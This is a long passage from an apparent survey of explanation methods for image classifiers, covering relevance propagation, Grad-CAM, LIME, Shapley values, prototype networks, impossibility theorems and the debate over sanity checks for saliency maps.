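Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit without tracing a path from a baseline image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, whose "relevance" is the logit itself, and work back towards the pixels. At each step, a neuron k passes its relevance R_k to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

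R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. They receive 4.5 and 1.5, and the total is still 6.

When contributions have opposite signs, the formula can assign very large amounts of relevance. If the inputs contributed 3 and −1, it assigns them 9 and −3, and the amounts grow without limit as the two contributions come closer to cancelling. One remedy is to add a small number to the denominator. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001. Another is the alpha-beta rule, which divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. In this example, α = 2 and β = 1 give 12 and −6, while α = 1 and β = 0 give 6 and 0.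 *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that α = 2 and β = 1 produce sharp, attractive maps. Every version of the alpha-beta rule preserves the total of 6, so preserving the total does not determine how much credit each input should get. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this by defining their method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

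Relevance propagation can also give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad cannot do this, because it depends only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable. But if a faithful explanation should match the steps of a model's computation, two networks that take different steps to the same answer might reasonably receive different explanations.

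These methods sometimes give the same result. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work as showing that, in ReLU networks, integrated gradients and one form of relevance propagation both equal the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. This is not always true of integrated gradients. In the one-input network, the gradient times the input is 0 × 2 = 0, but integrated gradients give 1 because of the constant inside the ReLU. In a ReLU network without such constants, the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input, so the two calculations agree.

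### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last grid of the feature extractor instead of continuing to the pixels. Grad-CAM gives each channel k of that grid a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's values, and then adds up the weighted channels in each cell:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

Map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

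Here A^k is the grid of values for channel k and Z is the number of cells. The final ReLU removes cells that count against the class. For VGG-16 the map has 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity maps in much the same way, and both methods rely on the same assumption about which pixels a latent patch describes.

If a classifier averages its latent patches and takes a weighted sum, the map before the final ReLU shows exactly how much each latent patch contributes to the logit, apart from a constant factor and any fixed term. The last steps of such a network can therefore be inspected as easily as those of a prototype network. However, each patch's contribution is a weighted sum of channel values, and nobody may know what a channel represents.

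Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether their maps find objects. On ImageNet, with one guess per picture, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of pictures and plain gradients on 61.1%. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that the early methods, including Grad-CAM, were all introduced without quantitative evaluation. The localisation results show that this claim is too strong. But they measure whether a map matches the object's position, and if a network relied on the background, a faithful map should miss the object. Testing faithfulness requires a different experiment, such as randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes.

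### Hiding parts of the photograph

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. Evidently, the part of a photograph that activates a feature most strongly is not always the part that most affects the classification.

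LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides many regions at once. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them and records the class probability f(z) for each altered picture z. Then it fits a weighted sum g, in which z′_i is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is grey:

g(z′) = Σ_i w_i z′_i

The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. A limit on the number of regions with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. For one photograph, a network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. LIME selected a different set of regions for each label, and the fretboard appeared to explain why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Greying out regions cannot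 reveal some reasons for a classification, such as a sepia tint that leads a classifier to label a photograph "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

Hiding regions one at a time can mislead when they work together. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging the effect of revealing a region over every possible order of revealing them all. With M regions, the value for region i is

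φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i, and f(S) is the network's output when only those regions are visible. A 7 by 7 grid of regions has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, possible sets, so in practice researchers use approximations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed how to estimate the values with a regression like LIME's but with different weights. Their method, SHAP, remains in use, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes it as suitable for any machine learning model.

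Another small function from Sundararajan and colleagues, min(x₁, x₂), shows how far the methods can differ. It returns the smaller of its two inputs. The table gives the scores for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Hiding one input at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |

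The output is 1, and only x₁ currently limits it, so the gradient and integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so hiding them one at a time gives each input full credit. Shapley values split the credit because the output rises only when the second input is added, whichever input that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between their own method, integrated gradients, and Shapley values somewhat subjective. All the scores in the table are correct for this function, but a reader who saw only one set might draw the wrong conclusion about x₂.

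Methods that hide parts of the input can also mislead. A photograph with grey patches may be unlike any image in the network's training data, so the score may fall because the picture is unusual rather than because the hidden region mattered.

### What each kind of explanation tells a reader

For the red-bellied woodpecker, a saliency map of the logit might highlight the head. ProtoPNet also highlights the head, but it shows a similar head from a particular training photograph and gives the number of points the match adds to the species' score, 7.669. A reader can compare the two heads and disagree that they are alike, which isn't possible with a saliency map because it provides nothing to compare the head with. In their account of ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that highlight the whole bird, those that highlight its parts, and their own, which also shows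 the stored cases that the parts resemble.

Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values, like prototype networks, produce numbers that add up to an output or to a change in it. But they divide the total among pixels or regions, and a single pixel's score means little to a person. The scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values also depend on a baseline or on how a missing region is defined. The prototype network's 7.669 points, by contrast, are a term in the sum that the network itself computed.

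Saliency methods have one advantage, which is that they can cover more of the network. Integrated gradients relate the logit to the pixels through the whole network, whereas the points in a prototype explanation only cover the steps from the similarity scores to the logit. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues observe in *Keep the Faith* (2023) that classifying by similar cases shows what contributed to a prediction but not how the model transformed the image to get there. For example, the stored head does not show which of its properties produced the match, and a saliency map would at best narrow this down to a location.

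### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that medicine, criminal justice and similar fields should use models that people can understand directly. The case rests partly on the claim that such models need not be less accurate, and partly on an argument about explanations, which runs as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains.
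2. If it agreed with the model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. A useful post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases.
4. A user who cannot tell which cases these are cannot safely trust the explanation, or the model on the strength of it.

Rudin notes that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even an explanation that matches every prediction could rely on different features than the model does. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Because the simple model used race, they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Rudin would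 call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Critics also object that saliency maps leave out too much even when they are right. A map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The husky map therefore explains the correct label no better than the flute map explains the wrong one. Readers can't see this problem in papers that print only the map for the correct class.

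Defenders of post hoc methods accept part of the argument. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but conclude that a complex model needs a simpler approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful without describing the whole model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the photograph being explained, and they suggest measuring the match on the altered pictures and reporting it to the user. This partly answers the fourth step, because a poor match would warn the user. A good match is weaker evidence, because it is measured on photographs with grey patches.

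The third step is also open to question, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. An occlusion map records how the output changed when a square covered each part of the photograph. It is an accurate record of those trials and is not meant to replace the network. A reader would be mistaken, however, to infer from it that the network recognised a woodpecker's head as such. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against second models that imitate the first than against procedures that report a measurement. In the COMPAS example, ProPublica's model was an imitation that learned from correlations among people, whereas a gradient is computed from the network itself and is zero for any pixel that has no influence on the logit.

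The objection from the husky example is harder to answer. Selvaraju and colleagues agree that several pixel-level methods give nearly identical maps for different classes, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for one label and the dog for the other. LIME also highlighted different regions for the guitars and the Labrador. But in these pictures the classes correspond to different objects in different places. When a network has to distinguish two species of woodpecker, the evidence for both is on the same bird, so accurate maps could look alike. Smilkov and colleagues subtract one class's map from the other's, which can show where the evidence differs but not what the difference is. ProtoPNet's explanation handles this case better, because it compares the bird with stored parts of both species and gives a score for each match.

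Sometimes a map can reveal a fault by showing which part of an image a network relied on, even though it doesn't show how the network used that part. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by whether there was snow or a light background, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations and 25 did so afterwards, while the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again.

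Post hoc methods also work on existing networks. Grad-CAM needs no retraining or change of design, and occlusion and LIME need only the network's outputs. A hospital that has bought a classifier can apply these methods the same day, but it would have to replace the classifier to use a prototype network. Rudin would say that the hospital should not have bought an opaque model for medical decisions, but this does not help someone who has to examine one already in use.

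The two approaches can be combined, because a saliency method can start from any number that a network computes. To find the pixels that contribute to a prototype's highest similarity score, Xu-Darme and colleagues apply SmoothGrad to that score instead of a logit and multiply the result by the pixel values. They also use a version of relevance propagation with a special rule for the layer that computes similarities. Wolf and colleagues estimate Shapley values for the distance between a prototype and the nearest latent patch. All these methods replace the enlarged similarity map, which is itself a cruder saliency map. Rudin's warning about separate procedures therefore also applies to the pictures in a prototype explanation, but not to the sum that turns similarity scores into logits.

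## What has been proved about each kind of explanation

Proofs can settle some points in this dispute regardless of how convincing an explanation looks. Most of these proofs show that a method fails for at least one network, or for every network of a simplified kind. Only experiments can show whether trained classifiers behave the same way.

### A method that redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation was an early attempt to clean up noisy gradient maps. It computes the gradient as usual, but at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels it also sets negative gradient values to zero. The resulting maps show crisp outlines of the object in the image, but they are nearly the same whichever class they are computed for. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

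Nie and colleagues analyse a small network with random weights that slides N filters over the image, applies a ReLU, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the results. The network has learned nothing, so a map of what matters to its logits should look like noise. They prove that guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image when N is large.

The proof follows one small patch y of the image. A filter w gets through the ReLU only if w · y is positive, which means that it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. The map adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight in the logit. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the filters reinforce one another, and the average of many random filters that lean towards y points along y itself:

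average of w over filters with w · y > 0 ∝ y / ‖y‖

The saliency map reproduces each image patch, whatever the class. With the plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the sum averages to zero and only noise remains. About a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

For trained networks the argument is only approximate. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the map reproduces only the patches that the filters let through. Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same. So the result does not apply to the plain gradient, although its maps look worse.

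### Logits that rise together

Plain gradients have a different weakness, which comes from softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can vary from image to image. Let g be any function of the pixels, and add it to every logit:

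ṽ_k(x) = v_k(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit v_k of a network leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. It does change the gradient of each logit, from ∇v_k to ∇v_k + ∇g. If g is 1,000 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the new network gives every photograph the same probabilities as the old one, but its gradient maps will probably all be brightest in the top-left corner.

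*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such an alteration on VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. Heat maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

Any map that depends only on differences between logits avoids this problem, because g cancels. This includes maps computed from probabilities and the maps that Smilkov and colleagues make by subtracting one class's map from another's. The shift doesn't affect gradients of the training loss either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that these gradients can differ widely between networks whose losses are nearly equal.

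The result proves that logit gradients need not reflect a network's probabilities, but not that they fail to do so in ordinary networks, where no g has been added. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary gradient maps look as sensible as they do. They hypothesize that the logits also encode how typical an image is of its class. When they trained networks to make this hidden model of typical images fit the data better, the gradient maps became more structured. If they are right, a gradient map for the woodpecker may partly show what makes the photograph look like a typical woodpecker, rather than what separates the bird from other species. For deletion tests, which remove the pixels an explanation ranks highest, they recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

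The last step of a prototype network has the same freedom. Adding 1 to the weight between the red-bellied head prototype and each of the 200 species would leave every probability unchanged, but would raise the head's contribution to the red-bellied logit from 7.669 to 14.168 points. ProtoPNet's training removes most of this freedom by pushing the weights for other species towards zero.

### Scores that add up but do not predict

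Several proofs start from axioms, which are conditions that researchers think any method of scoring features should meet. In an image, a feature is usually a pixel. Four of the axioms matter here:

- Sensitivity: if an image differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.
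- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output has a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

People often prefer integrated gradients and Shapley values because both are complete and linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two properties do not help users with the common question of how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat from its present value. The paper uses a narrower version of linearity than the one above, requiring that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function and baseline.

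A model with one feature shows the main step. Suppose the feature's value is 0.5 and its baseline is 0. Between 0.4 and 0.6, model A's output rises linearly from −0.1 to 0.1, while model B's falls linearly from 0.1 to −0.1, so both give 0 at 0.5. Their outputs outside that interval can be anything, so suppose both also give 0 at the baseline. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the feature's value minus the output at the baseline, so both scores are 0 − 0 = 0. If both models gave −3 at the baseline instead, both scores would be 3. A feature with a score of zero can therefore still affect the output, and increasing a feature with a positive score can lower the output.

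The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the present value. A user may have a rule that uses only the scores to tell the two behaviours apart. If the rule's success rate for each behaviour is its rate on the model where it does worst, the two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Two assumptions are necessary. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the interval of interest, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must include models that combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as the class of sufficiently large ReLU networks does.

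This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including three image datasets, and compared the scores with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the simpler tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which rarely have much effect on their own, so they are weaker evidence about the larger regions that people usually read off a map.

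The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their scores determine the model's behaviour. It also does not apply to plain gradients when the question is about a small enough change. The third exception is running the model again on changed inputs. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether ten pixels of a watermark matter, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Occlusion uses the same idea with less computation.

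Gradients succeed only on the photograph itself and images close to it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. They collect all the models that agree with the prediction, then keep only those that also agree with the explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first by a standard measure, the ability to fit random labels.

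For linear functions, a gradient is highly informative because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. For the class of all differentiable functions, a gradient is uninformative, because one can alter any function in the class to have the required gradient at the input while changing its values only in a tiny neighbourhood of that input. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees in general, but it is informative for shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the function has limited slope and curvature, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave image classification to later work.

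*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it is not stable. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so one should expect pixel rankings to vary when a network is retrained. The theorem still allows an accurate ranking for one particular network.

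### A similarity map that points to the wrong corner

The best-known negative result about prototype networks concerns the picture in the explanation rather than the weighted sum at the end of the network. Wolf and colleagues tested ProtoPNet's explanations against the axioms and call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies all of them. The weighted sum satisfies the axioms. The logarithm that turns distances into similarity scores breaks linearity, but only if the distances, rather than the scores, are treated as the inputs to that sum.

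The enlarged similarity map does worse. It violates completeness because a prototype's score comes from one latent patch, so the values spread over the enlarged map do not add up to that score. Cropping the map at the 95th percentile violates sensitivity because it discards every pixel below the cut-off, including pixels that influence the score. Wolf and colleagues construct a two-layer network to show that the map also violates the dummy axiom.

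Both layers use the same 3 by 3 window, in which the top-left weight is 1 and the other eight are 0. Each layer surrounds its input with a border of zeros. The first moves its window one step at a time and the second moves it two steps. The input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is lit:

```
Image        After layer 1    After layer 2
1 0 0        0 0 0            0 0
0 0 0        0 1 0            0 1
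0 0 0        0 0 0
```

Each cell of the first layer's output copies the pixel diagonally above and to its left, so the lit pixel moves to the centre. The second layer copies in the same way but keeps only four positions, and the lit value ends up in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging this 2 by 2 grid to the size of the image produces a map that is brightest in the bottom-right corner. The pixel in that corner has no effect on the output, because the first layer shifts it off the edge of the grid.

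The example proves that the information in a latent patch can come from somewhere other than the patch's position. It does not show how often this happens in trained networks, since nobody would expect training to produce these exact weights. The size of the receptive field limits the error. In the example, the field is five pixels wide and the lit pixel is at its corner. In VGG-16, whose receptive field is 212 pixels wide, a map could be wrong by up to about 106 pixels in each direction, or nearly half the width of the woodpecker photograph. The findings of Luo and colleagues suggest that typical errors are smaller.

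### Repairing the map with Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, replaces the enlarged map with Shapley values computed for the prototype distances. It also drops the logarithm, so the distances feed directly into the weighted sum. Exact Shapley values satisfy all the axioms but are impractical to compute, so ProtoPFaith approximates them by treating the choice of hidden pixels as random noise. For each possible number of visible pixels, it carries the mean and variance of that noise through the network in a single pass, then averages the results. Strictly, only the exact values are guaranteed to satisfy the axioms. The approximation still takes about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

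Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on the training image from which each prototype came, where the distance to the prototype is 0. They set pixels to 0 in each map's order of importance and recorded how far the distance rose. A more negative score means a larger rise. For a network trained on CUB, the score was −0.000446 with ProtoPNet's maps and −3.721 with ProtoPFaith's. The scores also differed by a factor of more than a thousand on dog photographs and chest X-rays.

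The gain is very large, but it was measured only on the prototypes' own source images. The test also probably favours ProtoPFaith, because setting pixels to 0 is similar to hiding them, and Shapley values average over the effects of hiding pixels. The new maps are harder to read because they often spread over much of the bird and the background, so no small crop can represent the prototype.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues casts doubt on this repair. Shapley values are complete and linear, and methods with these properties are no better than guessing in the theorem's setting. The function from pixels to a prototype distance is itself a large neural network, so there is little reason to expect it to be an exception.

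The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the image. The axioms and the perturbation test both compare the photograph with a baseline in which pixels are missing, whereas the theorem concerns small changes to the pixels' present values. ProtoPFaith may therefore correctly identify the pixels whose removal would destroy a match with the woodpecker's head, but still not show whether a slightly paler red would strengthen or weaken that match. Changing the colour and running the network again is a better way to find out.

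### Prototype sets that guarantee a label

People can inspect every term in a prototype network's sum of similarity scores, but they normally see only the largest terms. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that these terms can be compatible with more than one label. Its example is an invented network with five prototypes that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

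| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal. The second gets 137 for emperor and still 115 for royal, so the label changes from royal to emperor. In both images the royal beak is the strongest match, with a score of 8, so an explanation that shows only the strongest match would be the same for both.

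Soria and colleagues therefore look for a set of scores that is sufficient to fix the label. They hold the scores in the set at their actual values and let every other score vary between a lower and an upper bound. For each rival class, they set each free score to the bound that helps the rival most. This gives the worst case because the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the scores. They prove that if the predicted class still has a higher logit than each rival, any image whose scores meet these conditions will receive the same label.

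In the first penguin image, fixing the royal beak at 8 does not guarantee a royal prediction, because the other scores could be anything up to 8 and emperor could win by 216 points to 120. If the set also includes the emperor neck patch at 3, the remaining scores cannot exceed 3, and royal wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case. The guarantee depends on the neck patch, even though it counts against royal, because its low score limits all the weaker matches.

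Real networks need much longer lists. On the CUB bird dataset, Soria and colleagues had to include 217 prototypes on average to guarantee a correct prediction and 352 to guarantee an incorrect one. For car models, the averages were 12 and 141. Ten prototypes were enough on average only for handwritten digits. Another method they tried uses the distances between prototypes to tighten the bounds, but for misclassified birds it listed all 98,000 pairs of a prototype and a latent patch.

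They conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. That seems too strong for an explanation that claims only to show the largest contributions. The guarantee also covers combinations of scores that photographs may never produce, so shorter lists might be enough in practice. But given this result, the ten strongest matches can't be read as a complete reason for the label. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways. These guarantees all start from the latent patches, so they hold even if the match didn't come from the highlighted part of the photograph.

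## Experiments on whether saliency maps follow the model

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained bird classifier, so researchers cannot check a method's map against it. Instead, they have changed something whose effect on a faithful map they could predict. Some scrambled the network's weights, some planted a cue that the network had to use, and some removed the pixels with the highest saliency scores. These experiments often give conflicting results for the same method, and much of the work since 2018 has been about which of them to trust.

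### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, even though it has no access to any classifier. A bird's outline on a saliency map may therefore show mainly the edges in the photograph and contain little information about the network's decision.

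The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working down towards the pixels. After each step, the test recomputes the map and compares it with the original. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change. The paper applies the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomized in 17 stages, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

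They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The third compared the directions of the edges in the maps. The fourth was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random, which fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that the method approximately redraws the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did not change either. Measured by SSIM, however, Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did. Whether Grad-CAM passes the test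 therefore depends partly on the measure, perhaps because any two coarse, smooth maps look somewhat alike.

Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values gave mixed results. The bird's outline remained visible after several stages of scrambling. The rank correlation stayed high if signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, or nearly so, and the pixel values shape the map even if the gradients are noise. SmoothGrad's maps changed enough to pass, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that they came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector and never became pure noise.

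A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides one 3 by 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's output gets through the ReLU and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The outline appears even if w is random.

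In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of them. These networks could only memorise the labels, so they did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected areas. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign, so an analyst could easily mistake the map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

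### Replies to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike even if the saliency method is sensitive to the network. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too because the image contains nothing else. They suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photographs often show a single centred object.

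One set of experiments used tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random network would not single out. In one task, the images contained a digit and sometimes a drawn shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another task, each image consisted of two small ImageNet photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as well as plain gradients did.

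This rules out the strongest reading of the 2018 experiments, that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. The evidence consists largely of example images and covers only two methods. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model. They worry that a carefully designed scrambling test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods. Chaszczewicz adds that a failure may show only that the network's architecture is enough to produce a convincing picture for one combination of method and task.

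The choice of network matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled three detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They scored by hand how much the maps changed for guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. They conclude that passing depends more on the model than on the method. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify there and reduces to the plain gradient. The scores are subjective and rest on 15 detections for each combination.

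Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that scrambling tests and removal tests rank some methods in opposite orders. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced each map's 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did clearly better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and the gradient times the input. In the scrambling test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

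They trace part of the conflict to SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps A and B within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A worthless method would thus get almost the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

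The other part of the conflict comes from scrambling the top layers first. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its logits before and after were clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more after scrambling, according to a theorem in the paper. A faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, and a method whose map changes beyond a certain point must be less faithful.

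Binder and colleagues recommend the scrambling test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all. Five of the six authors helped develop relevance propagation, which their argument favours, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless of their involvement. They also concede that removal tests use implausible images.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise, and scrambles the layers from the bottom up. The other replaces the comparison with the entropy of a map's scores, roughly how widely they spread over the possible values. Its result is the relative rise in entropy once all layers have been scrambled, so an increase from 2 to 3 gives 0.5.

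With averaging, gradient-based methods did worse, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The entropy version reversed a conclusion from 2018 by ranking guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every dataset and network, and in some settings a map of random numbers narrowly outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one form of relevance propagation. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the three versions of the test on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74.

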